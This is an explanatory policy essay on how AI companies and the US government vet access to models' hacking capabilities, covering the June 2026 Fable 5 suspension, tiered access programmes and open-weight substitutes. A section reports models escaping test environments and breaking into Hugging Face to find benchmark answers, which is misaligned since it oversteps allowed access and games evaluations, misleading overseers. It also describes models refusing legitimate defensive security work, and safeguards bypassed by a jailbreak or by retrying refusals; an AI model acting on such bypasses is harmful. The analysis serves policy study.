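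The German blogger van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a similar interruption in September. Opus 5.5 stopped partway through a session, and the older Opus 4.8 took over. According to the on-screen notice, the newer model had stronger safeguards, which could sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Van de Meer applied to the programme the same day.

Users may struggle to work out what caused a block. Van de Meer points out that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Someone could therefore ask a harmless question and be blocked because of a sentence in a document they had never read closely.

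Two reports are too few to show how often this happens, and switching to an older model is less disruptive than refusing outright. But if the public safeguards block too much ordinary work, people who never wanted to write an exploit will apply for special access, and Anthropic will have to check more identities and relax the safeguards for more accounts.

High demand is already delaying reviews for Red Team Access. When the tiers opened, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. Its target for Red Team Access is now two weeks, and it warns applicants to expect a longer wait.

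### Refusals, withdrawals and the US government

In October, Anthropic said it might turn an organisation down if it cannot confirm what the organisation does or decides that the work isn't defensive. It also considers whether somebody could divert the access to another use, and whether a government could force the organisation to hand it over. Anthropic is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, although a government's own testing team can apply for Red Team Access.

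These reasons go beyond the applicant's honesty, so a reputable firm may be refused because of the country it works in or the customers it serves, neither of which it can easily change. Such a firm can still pose a risk, because legal pressure may leave it no choice about whom it helps. But a refused firm needs to know which reason applied, just as Apple's rejected developers needed to.

Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence or their circumstances have changed. They keep any lower tier they already have. The July rules offered an appeal form, but under the current instructions rejected applicants reapply instead. Reapplying works well when a document was missing but less well when a reviewer misjudged the application.

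Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing is useful because a firm that misused Red Team Access could lose that tier but keep Defense Access. Like OpenAI, Anthropic can also act quickly, but the customer has much less security. A testing firm could lose its main tool mid-job because Anthropic misread the firm's activity.

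Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access in depth, and Anthropic has set no target for how long this takes. The government may know things that Anthropic can't discover itself, such as a foreign company's connections or threats to a power grid. Consulting it in advance may also make another shutdown like the one in June less likely. But a European grid operator that wants to test its own network with the strongest tools now depends on a review involving a foreign government. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States.

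Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without another review for current models. Anthropic had chosen many of them because many people depend on their software, not because they needed the most dangerous techniques. A power company that joined in June can therefore be in the highest tier, while a similar company applying today would probably get Defense Access. Moving the older members down would have taken away capabilities they already used, but keeping them in Specialized Access gives some of them more access than they would qualify for under Anthropic's test.

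## The US government's limits on AI model access in June 2026

The US government now helps Anthropic decide who gets its highest access tier. In its most abrupt intervention, in June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. Fable 5 and Sol were both available to the public by 9 July, but the argument over who should make such decisions continued.

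### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a way of reviewing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, would decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to show the government a covered model up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got it, and choose those partners with officials.

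That part of the order does not authorise the government to require a licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

The agencies were still designing the review when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Before the release, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

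### The Commerce Department's letter

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to three senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

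Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to provide the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Foreign persons included people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some Anthropic staff. Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

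Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Applying one to the use of an AI model was unprecedented, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The legal basis for the limits was shaky. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Japanese. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

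Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as an export. If an American company gives controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not the model itself. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't already cover it.

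The best reply for Commerce is that a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them, a practice called distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), adds that some answers, such as those that help build hacking tools, might themselves be controlled technology. That argument would be much stronger for blocking dangerous answers than for blocking help with editing a letter.

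### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address can indicate a user's location but not their nationality. Identity documents are also of limited use. A US driving licence doesn't normally show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder was barred, because permanent residents could still use the models.

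The restriction is harder to enforce when the customer is a business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that the restriction could reach any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to a controlled model. If a Chicago company has built Fable into its programming software and employs one engineer from India on a work visa, Anthropic can see that requests come from the company's account but not which ones come from the engineer. Anthropic would have to rely on the company to check its staff and block anyone the restriction covers.

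This may be why Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 too. It knew which organisations used the model, but not necessarily every employee's nationality. When Commerce let Mythos 5 return, it avoided this problem by approving listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to the letter in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

The shutdown shows that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality within a few hours. With several months, it could probably have collected documents from individuals and required businesses to certify their staff. But it would then hold identity documents for a large share of its hundreds of millions of users, and many honest people would lose access because they had the wrong document or none. A foreign spy could still use an American's account, much as outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through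 a contractor's access.

### How each limit ended

| Model | Form of the limit | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Export licence requirement | 12 June | 26 June for listed US organisations, 30 June for others |
| Claude Fable 5 | Export licence requirement | 12 June | 30 June, with access back on 1 July |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Government request | 26 June | 9 July |

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although Fable is the same model with much stronger safeguards. This order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of customers more than the safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had weighed "diversion risks", the danger that the model would end up with someone other than those customers.

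Fable was open to the public, so a list of approved users could not help. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. After Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over when its other Mythos partners, including those abroad, could regain access.

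OpenAI never received an export order. The government asked it to start with a small group of customers, and it agreed. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration approved the roughly 20 customers. OpenAI described them more mildly, as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It didn't name them, and neither it nor the government published the criteria for choosing them. OpenAI widened the preview to other countries shortly before the public release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

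OpenAI may have had little freedom to refuse. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI had just seen Commerce use one of those tools on its main competitor.

### The security case and the objections

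Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an administration official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of acting so fast, which is that officials can restore access if they turn out to be wrong but can't recover a dangerous capability once it has spread.

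Officials may have worried about more than the jailbreak. According to a source cited in *The Shift*, by the security company Recorded Future, White House officials thought that people tied to China might already be using Mythos Preview. This would help explain a rule aimed at foreigners, though one source's account of a suspicion is weak evidence.

The evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic. The company tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, withdrawing Fable took almost nothing away from attackers.

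Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says the center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government could fairly answer that a bypass that exposes minor flaws today may lead to a worse one, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works on almost any request. But other companies' models carry the same risk, and Commerce didn't withdraw them.

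Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court with the administration, which had labelled the company a security risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. His reaction doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but without published reasons, Anthropic had no good way to rule out that motive.

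Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for an end to the limits. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that AI companies would now remove abilities that defenders need, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is real, while Chinese developers kept those abilities. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) lists what the signatories wanted in future: public rule-making, transparent enforcement, time for a company to fix a problem, and no more restriction than safety requires.

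OpenAI complied, but it objected to making government approval of customers the long-term default because this keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad. It accepted the arrangement as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. OpenAI loses sales while a model is unavailable, so it would probably have disliked the delay whatever the risk, but the delay does hurt defenders.

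Users outside the United States had the least say. Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing internationally only ten days before the shutdown, and the first group to get Mythos 5 back was entirely American. A hospital in Germany could do nothing to satisfy the Commerce Department, because the letter restricted access based on nationality rather than conduct.

In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay on AI policy, Leicht had predicted something close to this, arguing that restrictions which begin with real security concerns can later become bargaining chips, for example in trade talks. The essay recommends that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access. The companies would then lose money if Washington cut those countries off, so they would lobby against a cutoff. But a contract can't oblige a company to break an export order.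 The Commerce Department acted within days of the launch, so lobbying would have come too late to prevent the June shutdown, though it might have shortened it.

### Who should decide

A company that chooses its own customers can limit access more precisely than a government can. It knows its model, can watch for misuse, and can close one account without affecting others. The Commerce Department had to act through Anthropic, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model because of one report about a jailbreak.

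The company has a financial stake in its own decision. Wide access brings in money, so it may release a model too early. Sacks accused Anthropic of this when he said it had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A company also has commercial reasons to restrict access. Leicht points out that computing power is scarce, so serving one more customer can mean serving another less, and that a developer can't recover its costs if rivals quickly copy its model. A refusal on either ground could pass as a security measure, and a rejected start-up would struggle to tell the difference, as Apple's rivals do.

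Amazon held a large stake in the company its report damaged, so a simple commercial motive seems unlikely. Still, the government acted on a warning from a business that stood to gain or lose a lot of money from the outcome.

Government approval makes more sense when the people harmed would not be customers. The owner of a hacked power grid has no contract with Anthropic but can expect protection from the state. Officials may also have intelligence that an applicant is a front for a foreign army. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

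The June decisions had very little of that protection. Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the Anthropic letter and said they didn't need to. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were choosing who could use OpenAI's model with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Governments also have a conflict of interest. Spy agencies use unrepaired software flaws to break into other countries' systems, and Leicht notes that such an agency would like to know which of these flaws a new model can find before everyone else repairs them. The June order lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered, and early access would give the government this information.

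Published criteria that apply to everyone would restrain both the companies and the officials. An applicant could see what to change, and a reviewer could compare a refusal with the rule. Europe took this approach to Apple's payment chip and, more broadly, in the Digital Markets Act. Anthropic wants Congress to write the rules into law and apply them equally to all leading developers. That would benefit Anthropic, because its competitors would face the same limits, but the demand is reasonable because Anthropic is the only company to have received an export order.

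The main argument against published criteria is that they take time to write and go out of date quickly. The June order allowed 60 days just to design a voluntary process, and Anthropic released its models after seven days. Criminals can also use detailed criteria to work out which documents to forge, and criteria that are expensive to meet favour large companies. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

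Criteria don't remove the need for judgement either. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It covers how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work, and probably on the second. But it might score high on ease of use, because Anthropic says it mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials using such a scale would still have had to decide which score mattered most, but they would have had to explain their choice.

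For everyday applications, published criteria seem clearly better than private choices by a company or a government. Emergencies are harder, because somebody may have to act before anyone has checked the facts, and a company with a product to sell shouldn't be the only judge of whether to withdraw it. Lutnick's letter is a poor template for emergency orders, mainly because it gave no reasons and set no deadline for Commerce to justify the order or let it lapse.

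## Where the comparison between phone apps and AI models holds and fails

Apple, Google Play, OpenAI and Anthropic all take applicants through roughly the same five steps, but they put their effort into different ones.

| Step | Apple | Google Play | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Developer explains the purpose in writing | Developer files a form and a video, and reviewers try the app | Identity check for individuals, application and contract for organisations | Identity and a description of the work, plus proof of experience for higher tiers |
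| Scope | One function, for one app or a whole team | One permission in one app, for a declared purpose | Certain models, with fewer refusals | Permitted work in one of three tiers, with separate approval for client work |
| Enforcement | iPhone checks the app's signature | Store blocks the app's release | Servers check the project and the tier named in each request | Servers relax safeguards for approved accounts or workspaces |
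| Monitoring | Review of each new version | Review of new versions, and a new form if the use changes | Automated checks and account reviews | Stored prompts and answers, with some exemptions |
| Revocation | New profiles leave the entitlement out | Store removes the app | Servers refuse further requests | Servers refuse further requests, or the customer drops to a lower tier |

Apple and OpenAI are most alike in enforcement, because an approval from either company has no effect until the holder sets it up correctly.

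Google Play and Anthropic both ask whether an applicant's work is impossible without the capability, Google Play for apps that read text messages and Anthropic for Specialized Access. Apple lets developers try Family Controls on their own registered devices, but they must ask again before releasing an app to the public. Similarly, Anthropic approves a testing firm for work on the firm's own systems, and the firm must ask again before it serves clients.

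### Fixed code and open-ended requests

A Google Play reviewer checking a backup app can install it, press every button and compare what it does with the developer's form. A security tester applying to Anthropic can't submit their requests for a similar check, because they haven't written them yet and later requests will depend on what earlier tests find.

App review is less reliable than this contrast suggests, as the phone cleaner that spread Anatsa showed. Unlike Google, AI companies can also use classifiers to check every request as it arrives.

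A request often omits the most important fact, such as whose computer a cookie-decrypting tool is meant to run on. An attacker can also split the work across several accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming.

The comparison works best when an AI company offers its model through a product with a narrow function, like an app. Claude Security's users, for example, get a list of flaws and can't ask the underlying model for anything else. Anthropic can therefore test what the product does before releasing it, much as Apple tests an app. But a penetration tester couldn't do the whole job with such a limited tool.

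### How much one permission covers

An app with permission to read texts can read them only on the phones of people who installed it and agreed, whereas an exploit works on any machine that has the flaw. Someone granted access to an AI model can also use it to produce many exploits. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's GPT‑6 Cyber wrote 948 Linux exploits after reproducing 1,724 flaws.

Breaking into a company also takes many different acts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models completed 28.5 steps on average with their safeguards off. A real network would be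 harder, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, a tester hired by a company to attack its network may need help with every step, so a useful grant has to cover them all.

Apple can separate permission to block a game from permission to see how long someone played it, but the stages of an exploit are harder to separate. On ExploitBench, a model earns credit for making Chrome crash, then for reading and changing its memory, then for taking control of what it does next, and finally for running any code the attacker chooses.

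A defender may need only a crash to show that a flaw is real. Anthropic similarly lets Defense Access customers confirm flaws but allows only Red Team Access customers to write exploits. However, confirming a flaw is a step toward exploiting it, so a dishonest Defense Access customer could end up with part of an exploit.

Some phone functions are broad too, notably accessibility services, which let an app do almost anything the user can. Google's long struggle to write rules for those services is a better guide for AI companies than its fairly successful rules on text messages.

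### What revocation leaves behind

OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off a customer immediately, which Apple often can't do with an installed app. But the customer may already have what they wanted by then. An exploit, for example, is ordinary code that its owner can copy, sell or save for later. Apple had the same problem with the data Facebook had collected. An exploit stops working on a machine once someone patches the flaw it uses, but the AI company usually can't make that happen.

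Detecting misuse quickly matters more than cutting off access quickly. If a company takes a week to notice misuse, the attacker has had a week to produce exploits, even if the company then closes the account within a second.

### When a model exceeds its instructions

A phone app does what its developer wrote, even if the user would object, so a developer's honest account of an app is a fair guide to its behaviour, apart from bugs. A penetration tester's honest account of how they plan to use an AI agent is a weaker guide to what the agent will do, because the agent chooses many of its own steps.

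The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were apparently looking there for the answers to their security test, according to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. The Chinese company Moonshot has had the same problem. Its open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

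No question on an application form would have prevented either escape. The phone sandbox is a more useful precedent, because it confines an app whatever its developer intended. A tester's AI agent needs a similar barrier, but one that can withstand a model that is good at breaking out.

### A vetting calculation

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for reduced safeguards and 50 of them are malicious. The company catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. These figures are invented, but they show how vetting behaves when attackers are rare:

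- Of the 50 malicious applicants, the company refuses 40 and admits 10.
- Of the 9,950 honest applicants, it refuses about 498 and admits about 9,452.

Vetting has reduced the malicious share of users from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 950. But about 93% of the people the company refused were honest, so a refusal is poor evidence that somebody is dangerous.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much harm an attacker can do. Let the loss from refusing one honest applicant count as 1 unit. Vetting then pays for itself if a malicious user would do more than about 12 units of harm. A stricter check might catch 90% of attackers while refusing 15% of honest applicants, so that 5 attackers get in and about 1,493 honest people don't. The total losses would be:

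| Harm from each malicious user | No vetting | Ordinary vetting | Stricter vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 250 | 548 | 1,518 |
| 100 units | 5,000 | 1,498 | 1,993 |
| 1,000 units | 50,000 | 10,498 | 6,493 |

At 5 units, the company would do best to admit everybody. Ordinary vetting is best at 100 units and stricter vetting at 1,000, with the switch at about 199. This supports having several tiers, so that a company can be fairly relaxed about access to a tool that helps analyse malware and much stricter about one that helps attack a power grid.

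Even strict vetting looks inadequate if a single misuse could be disastrous. If each malicious user independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10% with 10 such users and about 5% with 5. Limiting what each user can do may then reduce the risk more than checking applicants' documents again.

The calculation also uses the same detection rate for all attackers, but an identity check stops a careless criminal more easily than a foreign intelligence service that can issue real passports. The 10 attackers who get in are therefore likely to be more dangerous than the 40 who are stopped. The check also can't reveal anyone's intent. Independent researchers and new firms will be mistakenly refused more often than banks because they have less to show a reviewer.

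Evidence of professional experience may help more than a passport. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because their long training also instils a moral code. Anthropic relies on a similar idea when it asks Red Team applicants for proof of experience. On this view, people who gain the ability from a model without joining the profession are the greater worry. They may not apply for access at all, because they can download a model.

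### Open-weight substitutes

The calculation assumes that applicants who are refused access can't get it elsewhere. Nextcloud's users could get the full app from F-Droid, but Android still asked for their consent. By contrast, an open-weight model runs on its user's own computer, where the developer can't check anything.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or put a classifier in front of every request. They can still train the model to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training. AISI didn't need to undo it for DeepSeek V4‑Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When the model occasionally refused a task, AISI tried again a few times until it complied.

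Honest researchers also look for substitutes. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the vetted programmes and safeguards now hinder both defenders and offensive researchers, who study how to break into systems. Some have turned to open-weight models. When the makers of one open-source AI agent tested their own software for weaknesses, OpenAI's Codex mapped out possible attacks but refused to go further, so they finished the work with Kimi K3 and GLM‑5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, a commercial model refused to analyse the attack logs, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

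An open-weight model may suit a penetration tester even if OpenAI or Anthropic would approve the tester's application for access. The tester can run the model on the firm's own machines without sending details of a client's unfixed security flaws to an AI company.

How good a substitute it is depends on the task. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives these scores on ExploitBench:

| Model | Availability | Score |
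|---|---|---|
| GLM‑5.2 | Open weights | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 32.2% |
| GLM‑5.3 | Open weights | 54.4% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Through OpenAI, with safeguards | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved users | 78.0% |

On another test, of finding and confirming flaws in source code, GLM‑5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 and Sol. Refusing to help someone find flaws may therefore achieve little, while refusing to help with a full exploit still denies them something. UK AISI and CAISI found an even sharper difference when they tested Kimi K3 in July. The model reached the last stage of ExploitBench in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. But it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

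Several groups have measured how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. AISI found that GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI reached a similar result for GLM‑5.2, comparing it to a model Anthropic had released four months before. Barry's study for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM‑5.3.

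These figures don't show that the gap is now widening, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind on 3 December, but that comparison covers general ability, not hacking.

The substitutes can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for using a weaker model.

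Substitutes reduce both the harm that vetting prevents and the loss from wrongly refusing defenders. Suppose a downloaded model lets refused attackers do three-quarters of the harm they had planned. Refusing 40 of them then prevents only as much harm as refusing 10 would have without that model. If the model also lets refused defenders do three-quarters of their work, the loss from wrongly refusing them falls by three-quarters too. Vetting is still worthwhile at about 12 units of harm, but the gains and losses are both a quarter as large. The expense of running the checks and the risk of storing thousands of identity documents stay the same.

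### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open-weight developer can't give one customer more access than another, so it has to decide what every copy will be able to do. Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before it released the model's weights in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

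Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin gives the results:

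| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1‑Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 did, so the public gained far more hacking ability from the upgrade than Moonshot removed. An attacker could also get the removed ability from V4.1‑Flash, another open-weight model, which scored higher.

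Even so, Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that makes its own safety measure look modest. Such cuts probably have limited effect because writing an exploit takes much of the same skill as writing and repairing software. Removing enough programming knowledge to make a model harmless might also make it useless to programmers.

Moonshot argues that its model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open weights help people check old software that seldom gets a security review. The second point is good, because the owner of an obscure system may never qualify for a programme like Glasswing. The first is less reassuring, because those closed models came with safeguards and monitoring, so their abilities have not been freely available.

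### The value of a delay

Strict vetting may still help defenders even if attackers can download a close substitute within months. According to AISI, the gap gives defenders "preparation time", when they can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

That time helps only if someone repairs the flaws. Mozilla began adding fixes to Firefox soon after OpenAI reported what GPT‑6 Cyber had found, so Firefox users benefited from the head start. The owner of an old hospital system that nobody updates gains very little, because the flaw will still be there when the substitute arrives. The backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing suggests that many owners are more like the hospital than Mozilla.

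Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users in an update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used the open-weight model GLM‑5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One exploit let a website take files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Vetting at OpenAI or Anthropic can't close the gap between fix and update, but software makers can narrow it by sending out updates faster.

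Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a much shorter delay: Z.ai held back GLM‑5.3's weights for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, and planned to strengthen its safeguards in the meantime. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but not to replace old equipment. Once the weights were released, the extra safeguards would also work only until somebody removed them.

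Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the longer delay for Mythos mattered as much as its supporters believed. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert thought GLM‑5.3 had since reached a similar level, and there was little public sign of disaster more than a month after its release.

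A wave of serious vulnerabilities then followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but is "nervous about it", and concedes that "fine" may be too mild a word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert adds that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get people to visit the website.

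The calm after GLM‑5.3's release is weak evidence that an open Mythos would have been harmless in April. By the time GLM‑5.3 arrived, Glasswing's partners had spent months looking for flaws with a model that most attackers didn't have. With an open Mythos in April, they would have started at the same time as the attackers. October's vulnerabilities are also inconclusive, because both defenders and attackers disclose flaws, and a rise in disclosures can mean that more people are repairing software. A better test would be to count how many of the flaws Glasswing's partners found in those first months had been repaired on most affected machines before an open-weight model could exploit them.

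## How AI capability grants could be given, audited and revoked

In 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their cybersecurity programmes, researchers proposed a strategy called "differential access". Under it, an AI company would decide who can use a model's hacking abilities, and to what extent, so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

### The 2025 proposal and its tiers

The proposal offers three approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. Under Promote Access, a company spreads a low-risk capability widely, perhaps with discounts or open weights. Under Manage Access, it vets users and gives more access to those it trusts more. Deny by Default is for capabilities that would let a small criminal group attack like a state. Only a few defenders get access to these, or in the extreme case, only the developer and governments.

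The company grades the model's skills in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state) and chooses an approach based on the highest grade, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. This is cautious, but it could deny defenders the model's harmless skills along with the dangerous one unless the company can separate them.

The company then ranks defenders by maturity and criticality. Maturity means good security and the ability to put new tools to use, and criticality means how much else would fail if the organisation failed. Applicants should first meet a baseline that includes moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour and a record of dealing with incidents. Big software makers such as Microsoft score high on both measures. Many power and water companies are critical but immature. Security researchers are mature but not critical, though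 under the proposal they are still valuable because they can find flaws in widely used software.

The proposal gives a sample of three tiers, which roughly match what the companies later built:

| Sample tier | Who gets it | What it allows | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major software and security companies | Nearly everything, including fully automated attacks | Anthropic's Specialized Access |
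| 2 | Smaller security firms, start-ups, researchers | Exploits that prove a flaw is real, but no detailed plan for attacking a named target | Daybreak Red, Anthropic's Red Team Access |
| 3 | Everyone else | Ordinary use, with safeguards on dual-use work | Public models |

The match is poorest for penetration testers, because their job includes planning attacks on named targets and the second tier's limit would stop a small testing firm from doing that. Anthropic instead asks whether the target's owner has authorised the attack, which fits the work better. Anthropic is also stricter than the proposal in the top tier, since even Specialized Access forbids destroying data or equipment. The proposal would give independent researchers more access through a scheme that lets large numbers of them write exploits under monitoring, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep individuals in their lowest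 tiers.

A company that can't serve every applicant has to rank them somehow, even though ranking comes close to centrally deciding who may defend themselves, an idea OpenAI rejected. Published measures make the ranking easier to challenge than a reviewer's impression would.

By the proposal's own account, its tiers could slow honest defenders, widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, and invite lawsuits. Strict limits can also leave defenders without tools that attackers have stolen or built. The most trusted holders are also the most attractive targets. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in one supplier's software update, which reached about 18,000 organisations.

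### Help for weak defenders and OpenAI's October blueprint

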